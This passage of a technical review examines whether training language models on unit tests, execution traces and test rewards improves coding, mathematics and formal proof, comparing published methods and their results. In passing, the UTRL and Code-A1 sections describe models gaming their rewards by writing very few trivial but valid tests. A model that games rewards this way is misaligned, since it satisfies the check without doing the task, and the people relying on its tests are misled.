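| `[5,5]`, search for 5, expect 1 | fail | pass | fail | −1 |

The best test is the one with a repeated value and the correct expected result. To write it, the model must find an input on which a plausible program fails and work out the correct output. Doing this is much closer to reasoning about correctness than copying a typical test.

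However, the reward depends on the trusted tests, so the model would learn to miss the bugs that those tests miss. If none of them contains a repeated value, `find_from_right` counts as correct. The good test on `[5,5]` then earns 0 for rejecting it, the same as the test with the wrong answer, while the weaker test, which searches for 7, still earns 1.

Wang and colleagues derived their reward from the use they had in mind for the tests, which was choosing among several programs by counting how many tests each one passes. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a generated test is correct. Let $p_{01}$ be the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. They assume that a right program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one, so it passes a random test with probability $p_u$. A wrong program passes with probability $p_u p_{01}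 + (1-p_u)p_{00}$. The right program's advantage per test is the difference:

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)p_{00}$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the right program almost certainly gets the higher count with enough tests. A simpler reward, which only checked that right programs passed, led to more permissive tests. Wrong programs passed 42.2 per cent of correct tests under this simpler reward and 36.5 per cent under the full reward.

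Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 competition problems. Averaged over both models and five sets of programming problems, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points. The share of problems solved correctly rose by 5.3 points when the model wrote one program, and by 9.0 points when it wrote 16 and used its own tests to choose one. Qwen3-4B, which already reasoned at length before answering, gained only about 1.5 points when it wrote one program.

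Wang and colleagues also trained a version for programs only, which helps show whether learning to write tests improved the programs more than rewarding programs alone would have. They report that CURE did better, but they made this comparison with only one model and one set of problems. They say the programs-only version's tests stayed inaccurate, so it was worse at choosing among its own programs. CURE also updates the model twice per step, once for programs and once for tests, so the two versions don't get the same amount of training from the same number of steps.

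*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, a similar method that trains two separate models against each other. UTRL uses one trusted program per problem instead of CURE's trusted tests, and discards any generated test that the trusted program fails. The test writer's main reward is the share of the code writer's programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. In the linear search example, with `find` as the trusted program, the reward for the four tests together would be 2/3, because they catch two of the three programs. The useful test on `[5,5]` keeps its value under UTRL, whatever other tests exist.

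The test writer also earns a smaller reward for the share of its tests that are valid:

$$R_{\text{valid}} = \frac{\text{number of valid tests}}{\max(\text{number of tests},\ \tau)}$$

The minimum $\tau$ is there because, without it, the model learned to write very few tests, all of them trivial and valid. The code writer's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. As the code writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find. The test writer's main reward fell from 0.626 at the end of the first round of training to 0.375 at the start of the second, then rose to 0.447 during that round.

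Lee and colleagues evaluated the generated tests on 945 competition problems. Qwen3-8B wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the tests were used to pick one. Tests from Qwen3-4B picked a correct program on 9.8 per cent of problems before UTRL training and 14.9 per cent after it. Tests from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 did so on 13.7 per cent, and the problems' own tests on 21.0 per cent. When UTRL and CURE used the same base model and training problems, UTRL scored 14.1 per cent and CURE 9.7 per cent.

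UTRL's code writer solved 15.3 per cent of the problems, compared with 15.9 per cent for a model trained on the problems' own tests, so generated tests can work almost as well as human-written ones as a reward. This result doesn't show whether writing tests makes a model better at programming, because different models wrote the tests and the programs. *Code-A1* (2026) also uses separate models, to stop a single model from earning easy rewards by writing trivial tests for its own code. Of these three methods, only CURE could show whether one skill helps the other within a model, and it measured only programming and test writing.

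### Learning to check answers in mathematics

In mathematics, there is better evidence that learning to check can improve solving. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had models solve problems with known answers, then showed them their own solutions and asked whether each was correct. The models earned a reward only for the right verdict. Half of the solutions in each batch were correct, so always saying yes would not help. The researchers compared this with ordinary training, which rewards correct solutions, and with a version that alternated between the two. These are average scores in per cent on six sets of mathematics problems:

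| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to check | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

Models trained only to check solutions did about as well as models trained to solve problems, and they wrote much shorter solutions. The largest model averaged 1,152 tokens per solution, compared with 4,458 after ordinary training. These models were also better at recovering from errors when the researchers gave them a partial solution containing mistakes.

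These scores do not measure how much either kind of training improved the original models. A separate experiment with the smallest model gives some idea, and the gains were small. Each version of the model answered every MATH-500 problem many times, and its most common answer counted. The original scored 52.2 per cent, the one trained to solve 54.2, and the one trained to check 55.2. Since random rewards have also raised Qwen models' scores on MATH-500, a run with shuffled verdicts and a test on a second family of models would make the result more convincing.

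Chen and colleagues also argue that the benefit goes only one way, because learning to solve did not make models better at checking. That holds for the two smaller models but not for the largest, whose accuracy in judging another model's solutions rose almost as much after training to solve (4.4 points) as after training to check (5.0 points).

This gives some support to the idea that practice at checking solutions helps a model solve problems. But both skills involved the same mathematics problems, so the result doesn't show transfer from programs. Judging a solution also differs from writing a test, because a model can give a correct verdict without finding an input where the solution fails, and guessing would be right half the time.

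### The missing experiment

A limited search of the literature found no experiment that varied only whether programs were paired with their tests and then measured performance in mathematics or formal proof. Two studies come closest. Zhao and colleagues measured mathematical performance under careful controls, but they varied the amount of code, not its arrangement. *MathCoder2* describes an experiment on pairing, but it paired mathematical reasoning with code, and no run included both kinds of text unpaired.

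*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the average score for predicting what programs do fell from 82.6 to 78.8 per cent when researchers removed half of the programs from the training set, and to 77.8 per cent when they instead removed half of the unit tests. Removing tests therefore lowered the score slightly more, although the paper concludes that adding code is more worthwhile than adding tests. Both changes also made the training set smaller, and the researchers did not measure performance on mathematics.

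Other projects use tests without including them in the training text. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, describes cleaning up training programs and keeping a rewritten version only if it still passed the original tests. Models trained on 15 per cent of the cleaned data performed as well as those trained on the full dataset. The outcome measured was again programming performance.

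The missing experiment would extend the ideal comparison from the background section, training one copy of a model on each of four arrangements of the same files:

- **Separate:** programs and tests are in different documents, far apart.
- **Program first:** each program comes just before its own tests, as in CAT-LM.
- **Tests first:** each program comes just after its own tests, as in the robot experiment.
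- **Mismatched:** each program comes just before the tests of some other program.

The mismatched version controls for document length, because joining files makes documents longer, which might help by itself. If a model trained on it did as well as those trained on the matched versions, the relation between a program and its tests would not be the cause of the improvement. A fifth version could keep the right pairs but make the expected values wrong, to test whether the model learns from the correct values or just from the tests' format.

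Researchers would then evaluate every copy of the model on the same four kinds of task: writing programs, predicting their results, solving mathematics problems and writing formal proofs. The first two would show whether training on programs paired with their tests had taught the model anything about code. If the model did not improve on those, it would be hard to attribute a gain in mathematics to the tests.

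At CAT-LM's budget of $20,000 per model, training five versions would cost $100,000, which isn't prohibitive. The harder problem is that a model that small, trained on so little text, would solve few difficult mathematics problems and prove almost no theorems, so a real benefit might not be visible. Researchers could continue training a stronger model instead, but it would already have been trained on many programs and tests, so changing how a few more are arranged might make little difference.

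## Training models to predict what a program does

A model can read programs alongside their tests without learning much about how the two are related. A more direct method is to hide the program, the input or the expected output in a unit test and train the model to supply it. A computer can check the answer by running the program, so researchers can produce millions of such tasks.

### Four tasks from one function

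This function adds up the first `n` odd numbers:

```
def f(n):
    s = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        s = s + 2*i + 1
        i = i + 1
    return s
```

In output prediction, the model sees the function and the input 4, and must answer 16.

In input prediction, the model gets the output and must find an input that produces it. Sometimes it can work backwards. *CodeCrash* (2025) gives models the example of a function that returns `x + 1`, where the output 17 must come from 16. If the function has a loop, the model often has to try an input and work through the code. Several answers may be right. For example, `f` returns 0 for 0 and every negative number. The checker therefore runs the function on the model's answer instead of comparing the answer with a stored one.

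The model can also try to recover the program from examples. Given that 1 returns 1 and 2 returns 4, it writes a function, and the checker runs that function on further examples. `return n*n` would pass if all the inputs were positive, even though it returns 4 for −2 and `f` returns 0.

Finally, the model can write out the execution trace, a record of the statements a program ran and the values of its variables at each step. These are the values for `f(4)` each time the program reaches the loop condition:

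| `i` | `s` |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 |

### Fine-tuning on explained runs

Models predict outputs better when they work through the code in writing first, so a lot of the research has gone into producing good explanations for them to imitate. *SemCoder* (2024) describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on explanations of what programs do. When it had to answer without explaining first, it predicted 47.9 per cent of CRUXEval's outputs correctly, compared with 43.6 per cent for DeepSeekCoder, the model it started from. On a similar task from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, it scored 38.0 per cent, below DeepSeekCoder's 44.5 per cent.

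CodeI/O (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea on a much larger scale, with about 3.5 million examples. In *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe how to make such data. A language model turns a piece of real code into a programming problem with a complete program, and a model or an input generator supplies inputs. A stronger "teacher" model then explains, step by step, how to predict the output or the input. The model in training learns to imitate the explanations whose final answers pass a check.

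An explanation can reach the right answer through a wrong step. To avoid this, Jung, Zhou and Chen start from real traces in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025). They run each program in a debugger, which records every executed line and changed value. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, then rewrites the record as if a person were working through the code. For `f(4)`, part of the result might read, "`i` is 2 and `s` is 4, so the loop adds 5 and `s` becomes 9."

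When OpenAI's o3 checked 200 samples for mistakes in the intermediate steps, it found none in 91.5 per cent of the rewritten traces, compared with 73.0 per cent of explanations made by the CodeI/O method. The rewritten traces still contain some errors because a model does the rewriting.

Jung and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 15,000 examples and compared the result with several controls. One control learned to write the program from the problem, another to produce the debugger's raw record, and a third to imitate CodeI/O explanations from the same teacher. The scores are percentages, and the average covers seven tests of coding, mathematics, science and general reasoning:

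| Fine-tuning | LiveBench mathematics | MATH-500 | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 56.7 |
| Writing programs | 33.1 | 82.4 | 69.7 | 47.2 |
| Raw traces | 3.1 | 84.8 | 63.5 | 36.4 |
| CodeI/O explanations | 62.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 56.9 |
| Traces rewritten in prose | 61.0 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 58.5 |

Rewriting the traces in prose matters. Qwen3-4B already reasoned well in words, and fine-tuning it on bare code or raw traces damaged that ability. Comparing the prose version with those two controls thus overstates its benefit. In fairer comparisons, the prose version beat no fine-tuning by 1.8 points on average and CodeI/O by 1.6.

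Almost half of the total gain over no fine-tuning came from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some of these tasks, such as tracking objects as people swap them, are similar to following a program. The score on MATH-500 did not change, and CodeI/O did better on LiveBench's mathematics despite its less accurate steps. The source programs also included mathematical problems and scientific calculations, so even the small gain in mathematics may not have transferred from code.

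### Rewarding correct predictions

Tang and colleagues looked at 50 output predictions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong. In 47 of them, the model correctly identified the code's purpose but made a mistake in tracing its steps. One program had a loop that changed certain letters for as long as the text contained an "a". The model treated the text "biec" as if it contained an "a", entered the loop and predicted the output "boic".

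To train this skill, the researchers generated short programs around Python's built-in operations. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on explanations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The average score on eight tests of reasoning about code rose from 59.0 to 77.1 per cent. Fine-tuning alone reached 61.0 and reinforcement learning alone 60.0, so most of the gain required both. Fine-tuning alone lowered the score on CRUXEval's input-prediction test from 66.0 to 45.6, because the model often failed to stop reasoning. The researchers did not test the model on mathematics.

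A reward for the final answer still pays for lucky guesses. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, introduces CodeThinker, which also checks the steps. The model divides a program into blocks and states the variables' values after each one. Let $\delta_j$ be 1 if the model gets block $j$ right and 0 otherwise, and let $w_t$ be a weight that is larger for more complicated blocks. For an answer in the required format, the reward for the steps is

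$$R_{\text{steps}} = 2\cdot\frac{\sum_t w_t \prod_{j=1}^{t}\delta_j}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The product becomes 0 at the first mistake and stays there. With three blocks of equal weight and an error in the second, the model earns 2/3, even if its values for the third are right. It earns a further reward for the final answer only if every block is correct.

CodeThinker raised the average score for output prediction to 82.6 per cent, compared with 79.2 for Tang and colleagues' method. Rewarding the steps contributed little to this gain, since removing that reward from a version without CodeThinker's special sampling method lowered the average by only 0.9 points.

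The average on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 43.3 to 48.6 per cent, although the model had no further training in mathematics. Most of the gain came from two sets, AIME 2024 and MATH. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the score rose from 13.3 to 23.3 per cent, equivalent to three more correct answers. On MATH, it rose by 12.6 points, but on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, it rose by only about 2. The original model also scored about 12 points lower on MATH than on MATH-500, which suggests that the two evaluations used different settings. The gain on MATH may therefore partly reflect a change in how the model presents its answers. Scores for writing code hardly changed, averaging 72.2 per cent before and 72.4 after.

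### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the need for a collection of programs. In their system, one model both proposes tasks and solves them, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Each round works as follows:

1. The model sees a few earlier tasks and proposes a new program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. If it fails, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system stores the program with its input and output.
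3. For program-recovery tasks, the model takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a short description. Python computes the outputs.
4. The model tries to solve tasks in which the output, the input or the program is missing, and Python checks its answers.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both its proposals and its solutions.

The paper calls the three kinds of task deduction, abduction and induction. "Induction" here means guessing a rule from examples, which is different from the proof by induction that loop invariants require.

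A correct solution earns 1. The reward for proposing a task depends on $\bar r$, the share of attempts in which the model solves it:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0, & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A proposal earns 0.25 if the model solves the task in six of eight attempts, 0.875 if it succeeds once in eight, and nothing if it never succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve, although the paper describes tasks of moderate difficulty as the best rewarded.

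The researchers tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the average scores in per cent:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 18.8 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.5 | 38.4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 23.9 | 39.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 20.2 | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

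These gains are large for training that used no collection of mathematics problems, though the model's own programs sometimes involved mathematics, such as Heron's formula for the area of a triangle. With the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Absolute Zero did about as well as a method that trained the same model on 8,500 mathematics problems and scored 38.5 per cent.

It is less clear how much mathematics the models learned. They were base models, which have not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has, scored 37.0 per cent without Absolute Zero training. The 14-billion-parameter Coder model also started below the 7-billion one, which suggests that the starting scores understate what these models could do. Absolute Zero's rewards penalize badly formatted answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to format answers correctly. The comparisons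 also don't include a run with random rewards, which have raised Qwen models' mathematics scores in other experiments.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues also compared Absolute Zero with six models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary coding problems. Those models gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average, but four of them started from the Instruct model, which already scored 37.0 and had less room to improve. The two that started from Qwen2.5-Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero gained much more from that same model, 15.2 points, though the methods also differed in their training data and other settings.

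Removing parts of Absolute Zero's method gives a better idea of what helped. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training on output prediction alone raised the mathematics average from 27.5 to 32.0 per cent. Adding input prediction raised it to 33.3, and then adding program recovery raised it to 38.4. Program recovery, the larger of the two additions, uses a kind of test reward, since the model must write code that passes hidden examples. Much of the gain may therefore come from a task that closely resembles ordinary coding practice, on problems matched to the model's ability.

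### Training on traces at scale

*CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter model. Its developers wanted it to learn what code does as well as what it looks like. They recorded execution traces of more than 120 million Python functions, along with runs of competition solutions and of the tests in real software projects. The training text shows the code, then alternates between the variables' current values and the next line to run. An ellipsis replaces any value that has not changed. Another 75 million traces are written as prose.

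The team added these traces in a 5-trillion-token stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Traces and similar data, including records of AI agents fixing software, made up about 30 per cent of this stage. To see what each kind of data contributed, the team trained 8-billion-parameter models on mixtures that added one kind at a time. SWE-bench Verified, in the last column, tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software.

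| Added data | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Changes proposed on GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| The same, plus traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| The same, plus agent records | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

This is some of the cleanest evidence on traces, and it shows a narrow benefit. Adding traces raised output prediction by 29.3 points and input prediction by 5.7, but didn't help models fix software. The experiment didn't test mathematics.

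The finished 32-billion-parameter model scored 96.6 per cent on MATH-500 and 76.0 per cent on AIME 2024. These scores do not show the effect of traces, because the developers also trained the model on mathematics directly. They used 278,000 mathematics problems with known answers in reinforcement learning, worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 in fine-tuning, and formal mathematics in Lean in the stage with traces. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored slightly higher on both tests.

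After fine-tuning, the model correctly predicted 87.3 per cent of CRUXEval's outputs when it wrote a full trace and 83.3 per cent when it reasoned in words. After reinforcement learning, it predicted 87.7 per cent by writing traces and 94.3 per cent by reasoning in words, although traces used fewer than half as many tokens.

### Where the simulation fails

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) examined this model's mistakes. Some occurred because the program ran for so many steps that its full trace exceeded the token limit. More often, the mistakes involved text outputs, which made up 46 per cent of the correct outputs in CRUXEval but 73 per cent of the outputs that the model got wrong.

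To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani had the model apply several simple functions in a row. With non-text data such as numbers and lists, it got every example right with five functions, though there were only ten examples of each type. With text, accuracy fell from 75 per cent with two functions to 25 per cent with five. Repeated small errors don't explain this drop, because the model averaged 95.3 per cent on single text functions, and if its errors were independent, it should get five in a row right about 79 per cent of the time ($0.953^5$).

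Rahmani suspects that the way models divide text into tokens causes errors. The characters "-." form one token when they stand alone, but that token does not appear among the tokens for "a-.-.b". A model asked to split "a-.-.b" at "-." may therefore fail to find the separator.

Rahmani also tested long runs, in which a program rearranges the values of five variables up to 128 times. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because the model wrote down the wrong next line of code. When he supplied the correct line each time, the model updated the values reliably and still had 90 per cent accuracy after 128 steps.

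Rewriting the failed programs to show more intermediate values raised accuracy only a little, from 85.0 to 90.4 per cent on CRUXEval and by 3 to 5 points on the text functions.

### The same program, written differently

A model that follows what a program does should give the same answer when the code changes but its behaviour doesn't. The probes in the robot experiment did not test this. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested nine models on programs rewritten in five ways. These are some of their results on LiveCodeBench, in per cent of programs whose output the model predicted correctly:

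| Model | Original | Variables renamed | `for` changed to `while` | Last passes moved out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 62.4 | 40.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 76.6 | 49.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 29.6 |

The table doesn't fully support Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's conclusion that even the best models lack a stable understanding of code. In the last column, all nine models kept between 24 and 33 per cent of their original score, however strong they were. Such a uniform drop would be odd if it came from the models' mistakes. Perhaps only about 30 per cent of the programs had a suitable loop, and the researchers counted the others as failures. They also created as many as two versions of each program, which may have given models a second chance and would explain why renaming variables raised most scores.

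Comparing models on the same rewrite avoids part of this problem. GPT-5.2 solved 98.5 per cent of the programs after renaming, so nearly all must have had a renamed version. Gemini 3's fall to 68.1 per cent is therefore better evidence that its predictions depended on names. Similarly, at least 72.4 per cent of the programs had a version with a `while` loop, and Gemini 3 solved only 55.3 per cent.

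Experts also read the explanation for every correct prediction on the original programs. They judged the reasoning flawed in 50 per cent of Mistral's correct answers, 16.1 per cent of SemCoder's, and 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the two strongest models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 may have seen these programs in training, since both models were released after the benchmark.

CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench contain short, self-contained programs. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) uses code from real projects, where an input may be an object with many parts instead of a number or a list. The models receive the object's structure as a hint and only have to fill in the values. The paper argues that, even with this help, the results contradict the impression from CRUXEval's simple programs that models have strong ability.

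### One run and every run

Even perfect simulation is different from proof. In every row of the trace of `f(4)`, `s` equals $i^2$. This is the loop invariant needed to prove that `f` returns $n^2$ for every non-negative $n$, but the trace never states it. The values in the trace don't establish it either, because they also fit

$$s = i^2 + i(i-1)(i-2)(i-3)(i-4)$$

The added product is 0 whenever $i$ is from 0 to 4. When $i$ is 5, this formula gives 145, while the program gives 25. A longer trace would rule out this formula, but another formula could be made to fit it.

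The proof uses an arbitrary $i$ instead of particular numbers. Suppose $s = i^2$ at the start of a pass. The loop adds $2i+1$, so the new value of `s` is $i^2+2i+1 = (i+1)^2$. It then adds 1 to `i`, so `s` is again the square of `i`. Both variables start at 0, so $s = i^2$ also holds before the loop. Since `i` goes up by 1 each time, it equals $n$ when the loop stops, and the result is $n^2$.

A model can predict every value in a trace without taking this step, and training on traces doesn't reward taking it. Some versions of the training come closer. CodeThinker treats an outer loop as a single block, so the model must give the values after the whole loop. In one example, the loop adds the numbers from 0 to 999, and the model has to state the total, 499,500. The practical way to find it is to use a general formula, $n(n-1)/2$, but the reward depends only on the total. Code World Model's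 prose traces can include general remarks, such as that an operation preserves the structure of the data, but the developers filtered these traces by their final output, which doesn't show whether such remarks are true.

None of the controlled comparisons of these methods measured formal proof. The closest test, in *CWM*, was whether models could tell if short Python programs stop on every input, which no finite set of traces can settle in general. Code World Model and Qwen3-32B were both correct about 94 per cent of the time after reasoning, so there was no sign of an advantage from traces. To answer that a program might run forever, a model had to give an input on which the program was still running after five seconds, but an answer that it always stops only had to match the known answer, and no proof was required. In one example, Code World Model tried several inputs and concluded that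 the program would stop on all of them.

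## Rewarding models for passing tests, and the effect on mathematics

Predicting a program's output trains a model on existing code, whereas with a *test reward* the model writes a program and is rewarded if it passes its tests. Developers use test rewards to improve coding, which works well, but the effect on mathematics is much less certain. After training on coding problems alone, some models gained a few points in mathematics and others lost a few. The cleanest comparison, which used a model from outside Alibaba's Qwen family, showed no change.

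### How a test reward changes a model

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath*, or a close variant of it. For each coding problem, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes several answers, each with some reasoning and a program.
2. A checker extracts each program and runs it on the problem's tests.
3. A program that passes every test within the time limit earns a reward of 1. Any other program earns 0.
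4. The system compares each reward with the rest of the group, which gives the answer's *group-relative advantage*.
5. An update makes every token of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Take a group of $G$ answers, and let $r_i$ be the reward for answer $i$. If $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around that mean, the advantage is

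$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model writes four programs for the linear search from the background section. The three tests search `[4,7,9]` for 7, `[4,7,9]` for 2, and `[5,5]` for 5. The four programs' rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| Program | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | 3 | 1 | +1.73 |
| `find_from_right` | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
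| `find`, but with `<=` in the loop condition | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Always returns the length | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The two nearly correct programs get the same penalty as the useless one. The penalty also applies to all the reasoning before the program, including any sound steps.

If all four programs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, and developers usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all four pass. A model can therefore learn only from problems that it solves sometimes. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

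$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem one time in ten, the chance that at least one of its answers is correct is 34 per cent with four answers and 81 per cent with 16.

Developers choose their problems and group sizes accordingly. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got better results with 16 answers per problem than with four, but no significant further gain with 32. They discarded a group and drew another problem when all the answers in the group earned the same reward.

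Partial credit is another way to keep some training signal. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on logic puzzles so hard that it rarely filled in every cell correctly. Training collapsed with an all-or-nothing reward. Rewarding the share of correct cells worked better, though on easier puzzles the all-or-nothing reward gave the best final result.

### Training on code, then measuring mathematics

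Chaabane and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Their model, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, has 7 billion parameters and is not based on Qwen. After fine-tuning it on about 3 million examples, mostly of worked reasoning, they trained separate copies by reinforcement learning on different kinds of problem. These are the scores in per cent:

| Reinforcement learning | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
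|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 64.6 |
| Mathematics only | 83.1 | 68.6 |
| Code only | 79.2 | 70.8 |
| Mathematics, then code | 82.1 | 69.6 |
| Both mixed together | 79.7 | 67.1 |

Training on code raised the coding score by 6.2 points and lowered the mathematics score by 0.4 points, which is well within the noise. AIME has only 30 problems, and Chaabane and colleagues averaged 16 answers to each. Another team reported a standard error of 1.8 points for averages of that kind on AIME 2024. Even the 3.5-point gain from mathematics training is not far above the noise. The table also gives the best results seen during each run, which tends to inflate the trained models' scores.

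Li and colleagues found that the effect of code training depended on the starting model. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 on 12,000 coding problems. Each cell gives the score before training, then the score after. Countdown is a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Countdown | MBPP |
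|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.4 / 50.8 | 10.0 / 6.7 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 64.8 / 67.4 |
| Instruct | 69.0 / 72.0 | 13.3 / 16.7 | 24.4 / 22.6 | 62.8 / 68.4 |

The changes on AIME 2024 amount to one problem each. On MATH-500, the base version lost 28 problems and the instruct version gained 15.

The base version may not have become worse at mathematics. Li and colleagues looked at its answers and concluded that code training had made their format rigid and inconsistent, so the grader often failed to find the final answer. Formatting also mattered in another of their experiments, where the instruct version, after training on logic puzzles, scored 73.2 per cent on MATH-500 with the prompt layout used in training and 1.8 per cent with Qwen's usual layout.

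Some gains could also come from better answer formatting. The base version's score on one set of logic puzzles rose from 0.3 to 31.2 per cent after code training, and to about 21 per cent after mathematics training. It is more likely that the model learned to give its answers in a form the grader could read than that such different kinds of training taught it the same logic.

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with two versions of Qwen2.5 already trained to imitate long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They trained these models on mathematics first and then on code. They kept the two separate because checking 1,024 programs took about 552 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for 1,024 mathematics answers.

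| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, at the start | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| after mathematics | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 37.6 |
| after code | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 44.1 |
| 14 billion parameters, at the start | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| after mathematics | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| after code | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 54.9 |

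The code stage changed AIME scores by between −0.9 and +1.0 points, which is about the size of the noise even though Chen and colleagues averaged 64 answers per problem. The code stage therefore had no measurable effect on mathematics. This doesn't show what code training would do by itself, because the mathematics stage may already have produced any improvement that code training could bring.

Chen and colleagues also evaluated DeepCoder-14B, which another group had trained from the same 14-billion-parameter model on coding problems alone. DeepCoder scored 71.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 56.1 per cent on AIME 2025, 1.3 and 5.9 points above the starting model. The gain on AIME 2025 is too large to be sampling noise, and it is the best evidence in these results that rewarding a model for passing tests can improve its mathematics. But it was measured on one model and 30 problems.

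### Learning to recognize a correct program

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for choosing a correct solution to a problem instead of writing one. The model chose from up to 16 solutions, at most half of them correct. Unit tests had already sorted the programs into right and wrong, but the model did not see the results, so it had to work out from the code which programs would pass. This is closer to reasoning about correctness than writing a program is.

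They trained one copy of the model on programs and another on mathematics solutions. Each copy then picked one of eight solutions that the original model had written. The mathematics column shows the average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT).

| Training | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 34.7 |
| Choosing programs | 42.6 | 36.8 |
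| Choosing mathematics solutions | 51.8 | 36.5 |

Training a model to choose programs improved its choice of mathematics solutions by 4.7 points. The gain was smaller when larger models wrote the solutions, at 3.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Toshniwal and colleagues describe the improvement as limited, which is fair given that training on mathematics itself added 13.9 points, but training on code alone did improve performance on a mathematical task that requires checking.

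### Does mathematics help code more than code helps mathematics?

All three teams that found little or no benefit to mathematics from code training also found that mathematics training helped with code. In the experiment by Toshniwal and colleagues, code training added more points in mathematics (4.7) than mathematics training added in code (1.7). Mathematics training transferred better only when each gain is compared with the gain from training on the subject itself. Mathematics training produced 82 per cent of the improvement in code that code training did, while code training produced 34 per cent of the improvement in mathematics that mathematics training did. For Falcon-H1R, the corresponding figures are 65 per cent and zero.

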